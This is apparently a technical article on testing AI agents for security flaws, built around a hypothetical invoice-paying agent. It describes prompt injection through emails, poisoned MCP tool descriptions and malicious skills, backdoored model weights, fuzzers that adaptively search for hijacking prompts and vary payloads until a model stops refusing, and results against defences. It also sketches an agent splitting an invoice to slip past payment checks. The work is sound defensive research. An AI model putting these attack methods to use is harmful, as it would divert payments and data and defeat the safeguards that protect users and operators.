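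Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors in controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. Cui did not count the other 20 as vulnerabilities because existing protections or limits on use were sufficient. The cases were not picked at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are. However, the 20 cases do show that an agent can be capable of something alarming without anyone having made a mistake.

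Besides dangerous data flows, Agent Audit looks for passwords left in files and overly broad permissions in the settings that connect an agent to outside tools. In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a security checker for Python, found 11, both without false alarms.

That comparison favors Agent Audit because the same researchers wrote both the rules and the test. Semgrep doesn't cover the settings for outside tools, which contained 10 of the 42 flaws, and it found only one of the 12 exposed credentials. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it would lose track of an order reference that passes through several functions before becoming part of an SQL command.

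| Analyser | Code examined | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 5,399 programs | Programs in which a prompt can influence a sensitive tool | 238 flagged; 73 of 100 sampled reports correct |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 repositories | Paths from a model's reply to a dangerous operation | 101 paths in 75 repositories; developers confirmed 7 |
| Agent Audit | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | Flaws found, of several kinds | 40 found; 6 false alarms |
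| AgentSecGraph | 67 repositories | Sensitive operations, whether or not anyone can misuse them | 23,866; of 22 behaviors reproduced, 1 confirmed vulnerability |

The analysers can't be fairly ranked by these results. Agent Audit's samples were full of flaws, so most of its alarms (40 of 46) were correct, as expected. Flaws are rare in working code, so most alarms there are false. A language model used as a judge raises mostly false alarms on a good agent for the same reason.

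In the OpenClaw study, the rules that found two thirds to three quarters of the known flaws raised about 3,500 alarms with Semgrep and 3,750 with CodeQL when the researchers ran them on the current version of OpenClaw. They checked a small sample of 50 alarms, and 6 were correct. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need almost 580 hours to go through the Semgrep list alone. All six correct alarms came from narrow rules that describe one specific mistake, not from the broad rules that raised the most alarms, so a team could reasonably start with the narrow rules and leave the broad ones for an occasional audit.

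Some flaws escape every rule of this kind because the faulty code looks exactly like correct code. If the company's list of blocked bank accounts omits a known fraudster, the code still looks normal. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* reports that, even with the extra rules, Semgrep found 37.5 percent of incomplete blocklists and CodeQL found half. To catch the rest, someone has to write down what the list should contain.

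### Loops with no limit

Static analysis is much better at finding structural flaws, such as a missing step limit. Suppose the order query finds no match for an invoice, and the model keeps retrying with slightly different references. Each attempt costs money and adds to the record the model must process on the next one. Unless the scaffold limits the number of steps, whether the loop ends depends entirely on the model's output.

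*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, an analyser that searches for such loops. It looks for cycles in which the agent repeats a costly step or keeps adding to its record, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A limit in the wrong place does not stop the loop. In one real project, the code could exit an inner loop that went through the model's tool requests, but the outer loop continued for as long as the model kept requesting tools.

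IAL-Scan reported 74 endless loops in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, or 92 percent. Hou and Wang also worked on AgentFlow and TaintP2X, so these results don't come from independent groups. A plausible reason for the higher accuracy is that reviewers could confirm a missing limit from the code, without deciding whether an operation was harmful in context.

### Listing what the agent is made of

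Much of an agent comes from outside the company, nearly always including the model and the framework. Tools may come from a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the agent may load skills, which are packages of instructions, and often code, for a particular task such as reading customs forms.

A software bill of materials is the inventory of outside libraries that a dependency scanner checks in ordinary software. For AI agents, the inventory also needs to list models, prompts, tools, MCP servers, skills and memory, and it should record which agents use each one. If a currency-conversion server turns out to be malicious, the company has to know which of its agents connect to it and whether any of those agents can also make payments.

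Existing inventory programs mostly leave out the connections between components. Wang and colleagues ran three of them on 100 agent projects. Trusera's program listed 3,615 entries, mainly models and software packages, but no agents, prompts or tools. Drako's listed 971 components, including 194 tools and similar capabilities, but did not record which agent each belonged to. Cisco's listed 141 entries and linked some agents to their models. AgentFlow, which can generate an inventory from its graph, listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. A longer list may contain more errors, so these totals don't show which program is most accurate.

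### Vetting servers and skills

Public MCP servers have ordinary bugs. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) gathered 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. In 81 percent of them, untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation. One server, which converted web pages to plain text, checked only that the address it received was not empty, so a hostile prompt could make the agent request pages from inside the company's network. The developers added a filter, but a user later pointed out that it was easy to bypass. Taint analysis works well for finding such flaws if the company can obtain the server's code.

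A tool's description needs vetting separately from its code. When an agent connects to a server, the server supplies a short description of each tool's purpose, which the scaffold puts into the model's prompt. Whoever runs the server can therefore write directly into the agent's prompt. For example, the description of a currency converter might include an instruction to send the supplier's bank details with every request. The converter's code could still be flawless, so an analyser that checks only code would pass it.

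Agent Audit can connect to a running server, list its tools and check their descriptions without running them. It looks for text meant to override other instructions, web addresses that could receive leaked data, and tools whose names closely resemble those on another server. Only three of the samples in its benchmark involve attacks through MCP components, so there is little evidence of how well it would detect a malicious description in unfamiliar wording.

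Good tool descriptions contain instructions, so a simple ban on instructions would not work. Shi and colleagues collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 public servers, and about 35 percent included conditions for use or security guidance as well as the tool's function. "Send amounts in euros only" and "send the bank details too" have the same form, so a scanner has to determine which one the company would want.

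Shi and colleagues used tool descriptions as a defence by adding security guidance to those of vulnerable tools. They also had the model reconsider each call before making it. With both measures, the attack success rate fell to 0.13 percent in a test with 792 malicious prompts. This is encouraging, but attacks can still succeed, and the faulty code remains in place. The result also suggests how much a server's author can influence a model through tool descriptions.

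Skills are harder to vet because they mix instructions with code, and harmful behavior can be split between the two. A scanner that reads only the code or only the text may miss it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* cites a report of more than 300 malicious skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub. It adds that vetting skills is not enough if the agent loads them carelessly, for instance by running a skill's setup code before checking its permissions.

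### Components that change after approval

A library installed at a fixed version stays the same until the team updates it, but a remote MCP server can change without any action by the company. The currency converter that passed review on Monday might supply a new description on Tuesday, and the scaffold would put it into the next prompt.

Agent Audit has a rule that compares the current settings with an approved baseline and reports any differences. A team can do the same for tool descriptions by storing a copy of each one at approval and refusing to connect to the server if anything has changed. This catches changes in a tool's name, description or expected inputs, but not new code behind an unchanged description, because that code runs on someone else's computer. If the server is open source, the team can avoid this problem by running its own copy at a fixed version. Otherwise it can only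 limit what the agent sends to the server and treat the responses as untrusted.

### Why scanners can't clear a model's weights

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its replies. Someone who controls part of the training could plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A backdoored model might handle invoices correctly for years and then pay any invoice that contains a certain phrase.

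A dependency scanner could warn about a model with a reported backdoor, but to find an unreported one it would need a pattern to search for. While a reviewer can point to the malicious line in a program, a backdoor in a model's weights may be spread over a great many numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Researchers have developed methods that look for signs of certain backdoors, but a clean result does not prove that a model has none. Testing will also miss a backdoor if no test includes the input that triggers it.

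Two checks on the model file do work, though they can be mistaken for a scan of the model's behavior. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm that the company received the exact file the publisher released, but the publisher may have unknowingly released a compromised file. Some file formats also allow code to run when a program opens the file, and scanners can find ordinary malicious code there. A company that rents its model through a provider's service can't run either check because it doesn't have the file.

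The cautious assumption about the model also helps with backdoors. If the payment tool refuses every account that is not on file, and the agent has no other way to move money, then a backdoored model cannot pay a thief's account either. To account for backdoors, the team should treat the model itself as a source of hostile data. TaintP2X discards paths that start from a fixed prompt, which makes sense against hostile users, but a backdoored model could misbehave on a prompt that no outsider had touched.

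### What an agent could do and what it will do

A path in the graph shows that an agent could do something harmful, but not how often it will. Xu and colleagues took the prompt injection flaws that OpenClaw's developers had closed and tried to reproduce each one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six still worked. The researchers attribute the failure of the others to the models' safety training. A static analyser reading the old code could report the same kind of path whether or not a current model would follow it.

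The graph also helps little when an agent misbehaves along a path that the company wants. The agent that splits an invoice for 10,000 into three smaller payments uses the payment tool as the design allows. A reviewer who reads the tool's code could notice that it checks each payment separately and never adds up the payments for one invoice. That flaw is worth fixing whatever the model does. But the team has to run the agent to find out whether it splits invoices once a year or every time the manager is away.

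## What do fuzzing and simulated attacks find in a running agent?

A team can find out what its accounts-payable agent actually does by running a copy with a simulated inbox and bank, and sending it emails until something goes wrong. Fuzzers automate that search. On ordinary code, fuzzing works well for three reasons:

- Runs are cheap. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs in a night.
- A crash serves as the oracle. Nobody has to work out the right output for each input, because a crash is wrong whatever the input was.
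- Code coverage, the record of which parts of the program a run executed, guides the search. When an input reaches a branch of the code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it.

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. All three advantages shrink when a language model chooses the actions. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) reports that the Computing Community Consortium, a US body of computing researchers, has advised NIST to re-evaluate fuzz testing for autonomous agents.

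### Slow runs and silent failures

Every step of an agent's run needs a reply from the model, which takes time and costs money. One large fuzzing experiment on agents made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about one per second. At that speed a fuzzer can't rely on random text to trigger interesting behavior, and random text is a poor input for an agent anyway. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) ran American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known conventional fuzzer, on an agent's tool for several hours. It produced no input that resembled realistic use by an agent. Fuzzers for agents therefore use a second language model to write a much smaller number of plausible requests or emails.

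Agents also fail without crashing, so a fuzzer needs other ways to detect failure. A fuzzer that looks for coding errors can monitor dangerous functions, such as the one that runs SQL commands, to see whether a harmless test value from the input reaches them. A fuzzer that looks for diverted payments can check the simulated bank's records after each run.

Conventional fuzzing still suits the scaffold. *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (Wickström, 2025) describes a test rig for a central component of the coding agent Amp. The rig uses a technique related to fuzzing that simulates events in a repeatable way. Users had reported corrupted conversations, invalid tool calls and sessions that seemed to run forever, and Wickström found these problems nearly impossible to reproduce by hand. The accounts-payable team could do something similar by replacing the model with a small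 program that issues odd sequences of tool requests. Runs would again take little compute, and the team might discover, for example, that the scaffold pays twice when the bank's confirmation arrives late.

### How AgentFuzz works

AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, looks for coding errors that an attacker can reach through the model. The SQL injection flaw in the agent's query tool is one such error. Suppose that the tool accepts only references that begin with "PO-", and that the agent also has a similar tool for looking up suppliers. AgentFuzz would proceed as follows:

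1. It lists the dangerous operations in the code, such as running an SQL command, and traces backward through the functions that lead to each one. The result is a call chain, here perhaps "order search, find by reference, run SQL".
2. A language model reads the names in the chain, infers what the code is for and writes an ordinary request that should trigger it, such as "look up order 4471".
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent on this request, records which functions ran and scores how close the run came to the dangerous operation.
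4. It picks a high-scoring request and changes it. If the agent used the supplier lookup by mistake, a language model rewrites the request to fit the order search better, taking earlier attempts into account. If the agent chose the right tool but the code rejected the reference, a constraint solver works out a value that would pass, and AgentFuzz substitutes it in the request.
5. Once a run reaches the dangerous operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it arrives there. If it does, AgentFuzz reports a flaw.

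With the settings in the paper, the score is

$$F = 0.5\,S + \frac{0.5}{x} - 0.2\,n - 0.1\,m$$

Here $S$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the call chain. The distance $x$ is the number of steps in the code from the nearest point the run reached to the dangerous operation. The last two terms keep the search from getting stuck. In them, $n$ is the number of times AgentFuzz has already selected this request, and $m$ is the number of times it has selected the chain.

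Suppose the first request leads the agent to the supplier lookup. The rating might be 8, for a near miss. No path leads from there to the SQL command, so the distance is infinite and the score is 4. A second request reaches the order search but fails the "PO-" check one step before the command. With a rating of 10 and a distance of 1, it scores 5.5, so AgentFuzz works on the second request next.

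The distance can add at most half a point here, while the rating can add five. Conventional fuzzers of this type rely on distance, but static analysis often can't trace an agent's indirect tool calls well enough to measure the distance.

### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services, all using GPT-4o. AgentFuzz tested each of 828 dangerous operations for five minutes and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34. The flaws had received 23 CVE numbers by publication, although one passage of the paper gives 27. The search took 69 hours, or about two hours per flaw, and model fees were at most about $7 per agent.

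LLMSmith, an earlier static analyser, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz raised none, because it reports a flaw only after its test value reaches the dangerous operation.

The number of flaws AgentFuzz missed is less certain. Its reported recall of 97 percent covers only the 35 flaws the researchers knew about. They also reviewed a random sample of 83 operations that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and found one that was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all the operations it passed, and its recall would be nearer 77 percent. This estimate is based on a single case, so the true number of missed flaws could easily be much lower or higher. In that case, the agent stored text from one request and used it dangerously while handling the next. AgentFuzz tests single requests, so it would also miss a malicious email that has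 no effect until the agent recalls it a day later.

All 34 flaws are in ordinary code that passes the model's output to a dangerous operation without checking it properly. An attacker reaches this code through the model. For 14 of the flaws, the researchers had to overcome the model's resistance before they could do real harm. Some developers had relied on this resistance, instructing the model to refuse risky requests instead of adding a check in the code, which would have worked.

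The attackers in these tests were users who typed requests directly to the agent. A thief who emails the accounts-payable agent has less control, so the team should have the fuzzer write emails instead of requests.

The same approach can find flaws that exhaust an agent's computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Fifteen of the flaws have received CVE numbers.

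### Testing tools and chains of tools

An agent can also misuse a tool because the tool's description is wrong or incomplete. If the payment tool's description omits that amounts are in cents, the agent may pay a hundredth of what it owes. ToolFuzz tests for these errors in two ways.

First, ToolFuzz generates inputs that make the tool fail, then has a language model write natural requests that would lead an agent to use those inputs. Second, it runs a metamorphic test, asking for the same thing in several wordings and comparing the results. In an example from Milev and colleagues, an agent with a map tool received four versions of a request for grocery shops near San Jose. One version returned ten shops and the other three returned none. In this second test, ToolFuzz reports an error only if the tool's inputs differ across the wordings, its outputs differ too, and a language model judges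 the answer wrong.

On 32 common tools and 35 that the researchers made, ToolFuzz found 20 times as many error-causing inputs as simply prompting a language model to write tests. These are reliability errors that can occur without an attacker, but a payment for the wrong amount is a security problem for an accounts-payable department.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. For example, the accounts-payable agent might take an order reference from an email and pass it to the query tool, which puts it into an SQL command. ChainFuzzer starts from tools that contain a dangerous operation and works backward to tools that could supply their inputs, directly or through a stored file or database record. A language model discards sequences that make no sense as a task.

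In a sample of 200 tool chains, only 9.5 percent of the first prompts led the agent through the intended tools in all five runs. ChainFuzzer raised this to 92.5 percent by comparing each failed run with the intended sequence and repairing the prompt, for instance by adding a step that creates a missing file. ChainFuzzer then inserts a malicious value and, if the model refuses it, tries different forms. In tests on 100 confirmed flaws, the original values triggered the flaw in 18.2 percent of 500 trials, and the varied ones in 88.6 percent. A team that tried only the original values would mostly have seen the model refuse them, and could have wrongly concluded that the code was safe.

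ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agent projects, whose agents used GPT-5.1. Of these flaws, 302 needed more than one tool. Outside content, such as a web page, triggered 140 of the flaws, and a malicious user's request triggered the other 225. The 140 are more relevant to the accounts-payable agent.

The flaw counts from ChainFuzzer and AgentFuzz aren't comparable, although 13 projects appear in both studies. AgentFuzz found only a tenth as many flaws as ChainFuzzer's 365. But ChainFuzzer identified only 199 tools with a dangerous operation, so it must have counted some tools more than once, presumably once for each sequence that reaches them. Fixing one such tool could remove several flaws from the count. ChainFuzzer's prompts also told the agent which steps to take, and an outsider who only plants text in a web page doesn't have that control. The results show that dangerous sequences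 work when an agent follows them, but not how often an agent would do so in normal use.

### Searching for prompt injection itself

None of these three fuzzers would find an email that persuades the agent to pay a thief through a payment tool that works as intended, because the tool has no faulty line of code to target. AgentVigil searches for text that hijacks the model, and the only feedback it needs is whether each attack succeeded.

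*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a collection of known attack templates. In each round, the program selects a promising template, has a small language model shorten, expand or rephrase it or combine it with another, and tries the result on a range of tasks. A template scores well if it succeeds often, and gets a bonus if it succeeds on tasks where all earlier ones failed. The program also favours templates it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't spend all its time on an early success.

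The main test ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates email, messaging, travel booking and banking. AgentVigil's attack success rate was 71 percent on the tasks used in the search, compared with 38 percent for the benchmark's handwritten attacks. On 173 tasks not used in the search, the rates were 65 and 34 percent. AgentVigil had five attempts at each of these 173 tasks, and a task counted as a success if any attempt worked.

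On this model, most of the improvement came from the starting collection of old attacks, which achieved 63 percent before any search. The search added eight points and is still useful for a team that wants to know about new attacks.

The attacks transferred badly to some other models. The five best texts against o3-mini succeeded on 19 percent of the unused tasks with GPT-4o and 4 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 25 and 8 percent for the handwritten attacks. All of these models are now old, but if the company switches models, testing the new one with attacks found against the old one may still make it look safer than it is.

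### What should coverage count?

Code coverage is a poor guide for testing an agent because the same lines run whether it behaves well or badly. The accounts-payable agent may execute nearly every line of the scaffold's main loop and of all four tools when it processes one legitimate invoice. If it diverts a payment, it executes the same lines with a different account number. Zhang and colleagues, who developed VeriGrey, argue that an agent's distinct behaviors come from the model rather than from branches in the surrounding code.

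VeriGrey uses the sequence of tool calls instead. It gives the agent a hostile text, records the tools the agent uses, and keeps the text for further changes if the sequence is new. It creates one extra variant for each of three discoveries: a tool the agent had not used before, a new step from one tool to another, and a new overall sequence.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads an invoice, queries the order, schedules the payment and emails a confirmation. This single run would cover:

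| What the measure counts | Number possible with four tools | Covered by one honest invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | 4 | 4 |
| Steps from one tool to the next | 16 | 3 |
| Sequences of up to five calls | 1,364 | 1 |

One run is enough to complete the first measure, but the last will probably never be complete. More seriously, a theft can use the same four tools in the same order and so add nothing to any of these counts. VeriGrey also records the arguments of each call, such as the account number, so the two runs would differ in its records. But so would payments of 1,200 and 1,201, and coverage that counted arguments would keep rising however repetitive the tests were. A more useful measure for this agent might count the different sources of the account number (the company's files, an email or a manager), but nobody seems to have tested one.

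There is reasonable evidence that feedback from tool sequences helps a search. Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks with GPT-4.1, allowing up to 100 runs per task. It achieved 70.7 percent of the attacker's goals at least once, compared with 59.6 percent without the feedback. The difference was largest for the hardest goals, which usually take more steps. VeriGrey achieved 43.3 percent of those with the feedback and 21.6 percent without it.

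That doesn't show that tool-sequence coverage measures how thorough a test suite is. Showing this would require comparing many suites to see whether those with higher coverage missed fewer flaws, which the VeriGrey experiment didn't do. AgentVigil also plots "coverage", but there the word means the share of tasks on which an attack has succeeded, which doesn't identify what remains untested.

Huo and colleagues say that there is no widely accepted measure of whether agent tests are adequate, and that teams rely on project-specific judgements. They suggest counting things such as tool-use patterns, memory states, handovers between agents and effects on the outside world. They add that one run may not be enough to show that a test has covered a situation. For now, a team can use these counts to find neglected areas, such as a tool that no test has triggered, but a high count is not evidence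 of security.

### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

A fixed set of hostile emails doesn't stay useful as long as a regression test for the old SQL flaw, which remains useful for years. Developers train models to resist known attacks, so a model's score on the set can improve without much change in how it handles new attacks.

In NIST's January 2025 evaluation of agent hijacking, testers first used the attacks that came with AgentDojo, then developed new ones against the particular model. The new attacks succeeded far more often.

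VeriGrey's developers found the same pattern in March 2026 with OpenClaw, the personal assistant agent. They took ten malicious skills from its public marketplace and tested them unchanged on three models. Then they let VeriGrey adapt each skill, with up to 20 runs of the agent per skill:

| Model | Original skills that worked | Adapted skills that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
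| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Testing only the original skills would have made all three models look fairly safe. The sample is small, and the researchers chose skills whose harmful effects they could observe automatically. An adapted skill counted as a success if it worked once in up to 20 tries, so these figures don't measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Still, the gap is too large to attribute to the choice of skills, since the same ten appear in both columns.

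Weak attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested four defences on about a third of AgentDojo's tasks, using GPT-4.1. They compared VeriGrey, which adapts its attacks to the user's task, with a simpler search that varies them without using that information. The researchers wrote the simpler program themselves, modelled on AgentVigil, because AgentVigil's code was not public at the time. The first two columns of figures give the share of attacker's goals achieved at least once within 100 runs, and the last gives the share of user tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

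| Defence | Simpler search | VeriGrey | User tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Put markers around tool results | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop if a classifier detects an injection | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Allow only tools chosen before the run | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

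Repeating the user's request seems to block more than half of the attacks in the simpler search, but it barely affects VeriGrey. The classifier works better but stops so many legitimate runs that the agent becomes much less useful. Restricting the agent to a list of tools works best because the scaffold enforces the list whatever the model reads later. It would do little against a fraudulent invoice, though, because the accounts-payable agent needs the payment tool for its ordinary work.

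VeriGrey had access to information that a thief would lack: the user's exact task and the tools the agent called after each attempt. But a thief can easily guess that an accounts-payable mailbox belongs to a system that pays invoices. It therefore seems sensible for the team to treat an adaptive search as a somewhat pessimistic estimate and a fixed suite as an optimistic one.

The fixed suite is still worth running on every change because it takes few resources, lets the team compare versions directly, and catches known failures that return. Before a release or a change of model, the team should also run a new search for attacks against the exact version it plans to ship, record the number of attempts, and add any successful attacks to the suite.

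## How many test runs does a claim of security need?

One run is enough to check that the old SQL flaw has not come back. The accounts-payable agent needs many more, because a failure that occurs in one run in a thousand usually won't appear in a short test. The number depends mainly on how rare a failure the team wants to rule out. The arithmetic is simple if the runs are independent, but they often aren't.

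### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose the agent pays a thief in a fraction $p$ of its runs on a certain kind of email. One run goes well with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.001, a team that does 100 test runs has only a 9.5 percent chance of seeing a failure. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the team needs 2,995 runs, the smallest $n$ for which $0.999^n$ is at most 0.05. A million runs on such emails after release would produce about 1,000 failures.

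| True failure rate | Chance that 100 runs show a failure | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

### What a clean result proves

In practice the team doesn't know $p$. It has a clean result and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. A common convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

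$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a team that sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but 300 runs can't show that.

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$. A team that sees one failure in 300 runs can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 percent. If the team had planned to tolerate one failure, it would have needed about 475 runs to claim a rate below 1 percent.

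The rule also stops working if the team repeats the test until it passes. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has a 4.9 percent chance of passing 300 runs in a row. If the team rewords the prompt and retests after each failed test, without changing the failure rate, the chance of at least one clean result in ten tests is about 40 percent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests the team allows itself. With ten tests, each would need about 530 clean runs instead of 300.

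### Comparing two versions

After changing a prompt or a model, the team wants to know whether the agent has become worse. Suppose the old version handled 90 percent of a set of difficult invoices correctly, and the team wants to detect a fall to 80 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call the power of the test.

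If a long record has already established that the old version passes 90 percent of its runs, about 100 runs of the new version are enough to detect a drop to 80 percent. In 100 runs, an unchanged agent passes 90 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3, while an agent that has fallen to 80 percent passes 80 times, with a standard deviation of 4. The team can raise an alarm below about 85 passes. This gives a false alarm rate of about 5 percent and about 90 percent power, because 85 is roughly 1.64 standard deviations below 90 and 1.28 above 80.

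If the team also has to measure the old version, chance affects both results, and each version needs

$$n = \frac{(1.64+1.28)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates. For 90 and 80 percent this comes to about 215 runs per version, or 430 in all. The team can store the old version's results and reuse them for later comparisons, provided the test conditions stay the same.

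Large falls are much easier to detect. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that sends 93 percent of tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71 percent on Wednesday, after the provider quietly updated the model. About 48 runs per version would be enough to detect that fall. Detecting changes in rare failures takes far more runs, about 2,500 per version for a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent and over 25,000 for a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. A gate that runs on every code change is therefore very unlikely to detect that a rare failure has become twice as common.

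### A third verdict

AgentAssay, the open-source testing program that Bhardwaj presented in March 2026, can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". It runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate, which is a range of rates reasonably consistent with the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and more evidence is needed.

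In one of Bhardwaj's examples, the required pass rate is 85 percent and the agent passes 90 percent of its runs, whether it is run 50, 100 or 200 times. The lower end of the range is 79 percent after 50 runs and 83 percent after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs, the lower end is just over 85 percent and the agent passes.

If the verdict is inconclusive, a release gate should run more tests or block the change, because letting it through would defeat the purpose of having a third verdict.

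Security rules usually need a much higher pass rate than 85 percent. To pass at 99 percent by this method, the agent needs 381 clean runs, more than the 300 from the rule of three, because the interval allows for error in both directions. Bhardwaj's sample configuration uses 50 runs and a required rate of 90 percent. Even if all 50 runs are clean, the range extends down to 93 percent, so the agent could still fail one time in fourteen. That failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts support tickets, but not for one that handles payments.

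Large test suites also produce false alarms by chance. If a suite compares two versions on 50 situations, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, an unchanged agent has a 92 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. AgentAssay uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence before any single situation counts as a decline, but real declines then take more runs to detect.

### Stopping early

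The team can often save runs by checking the results as they arrive. AgentAssay does this with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad agent than a good one.

The score starts at zero. If the good pass rate is 90 percent and the bad one is 80 percent, each pass lowers the score by 0.118, which is $\ln(0.9/0.8)$, and each failure raises it by 0.693, which is $\ln(0.2/0.1)$. A failure therefore cancels about six passes. For the same error rates as before, the test ends with a fail when the score reaches 2.89 and with a pass when it reaches −2.25, which happens after 20 passes in a row from the start.

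The test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90 or 80 percent, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test. If the true rate is near 85 percent, the average rises to about 80 runs. Bhardwaj's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34 runs, but the 34 doesn't follow from the paper's equations, which give about 54 in both cases.

A team can't get this saving by recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping as soon as the agent passes, because each extra check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. Wald's limits account for the repeated checks.

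Bhardwaj's experiments are weak evidence for how much the method reduces the number of runs needed. They covered five models and three kinds of task, with 7,605 runs in total. In the main comparison, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which is 78 percent fewer. But every run passed, and Bhardwaj had not introduced any faults, so the test always stopped at the earliest possible point. The comparison doesn't show how many runs the method needs when an agent has become worse, or how often it detects the decline. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberate faults are in preparation.

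AgentAssay also reduces each run to a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as its length and steps, and looks for shifts in these numbers. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86 percent of behavioral changes, while pass/fail testing detected none. Pass/fail testing had nothing to detect because no run had failed. A shift in fingerprint may also be harmless, and a run that pays a thief could have the same length and steps as one that pays the right person. The paper's headline saving of 100 percent comes from analysing old recordings instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that recordings of the old version can't show whether a new one is worse. All of these results come from a single author testing their own program, and none involve an attacker.

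Showing that failures are rare takes many runs, even with sequential testing. Suppose a good agent fails in 0.1 percent of runs and a bad one in 1 percent. With the same error rates as before, the sequential test needs at least 249 clean runs to pass an agent, while a fixed-size test needs about 530 runs and allows two failures. A fixed-size test of 230 runs that allows no failures would catch a bad agent just as reliably, but it would also reject a good one about 21 percent of the time. The sequential test can reject a bad agent sooner, because it rejects any agent that fails twice within about the first 190 runs. This helps a team that tries many prompts and expects to reject most of them.

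### What the runs cost

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that price, checking 50 situations with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The short runs in Bhardwaj's main comparison cost far less, averaging about $0.003 each.

The accounts-payable agent would probably be somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. If the agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,500 over the course of one invoice, the run costs $0.16 plus $0.06, or $0.22. The rule of three then gives these costs:

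| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost for one situation | Cost for 50 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | $66 | $3,300 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | $660 | $33,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | $6,600 | $330,000 |

Many companies could afford the number of test runs in the first row before each release, some could afford the second row for a few of the most important situations, and few would pay for the third.

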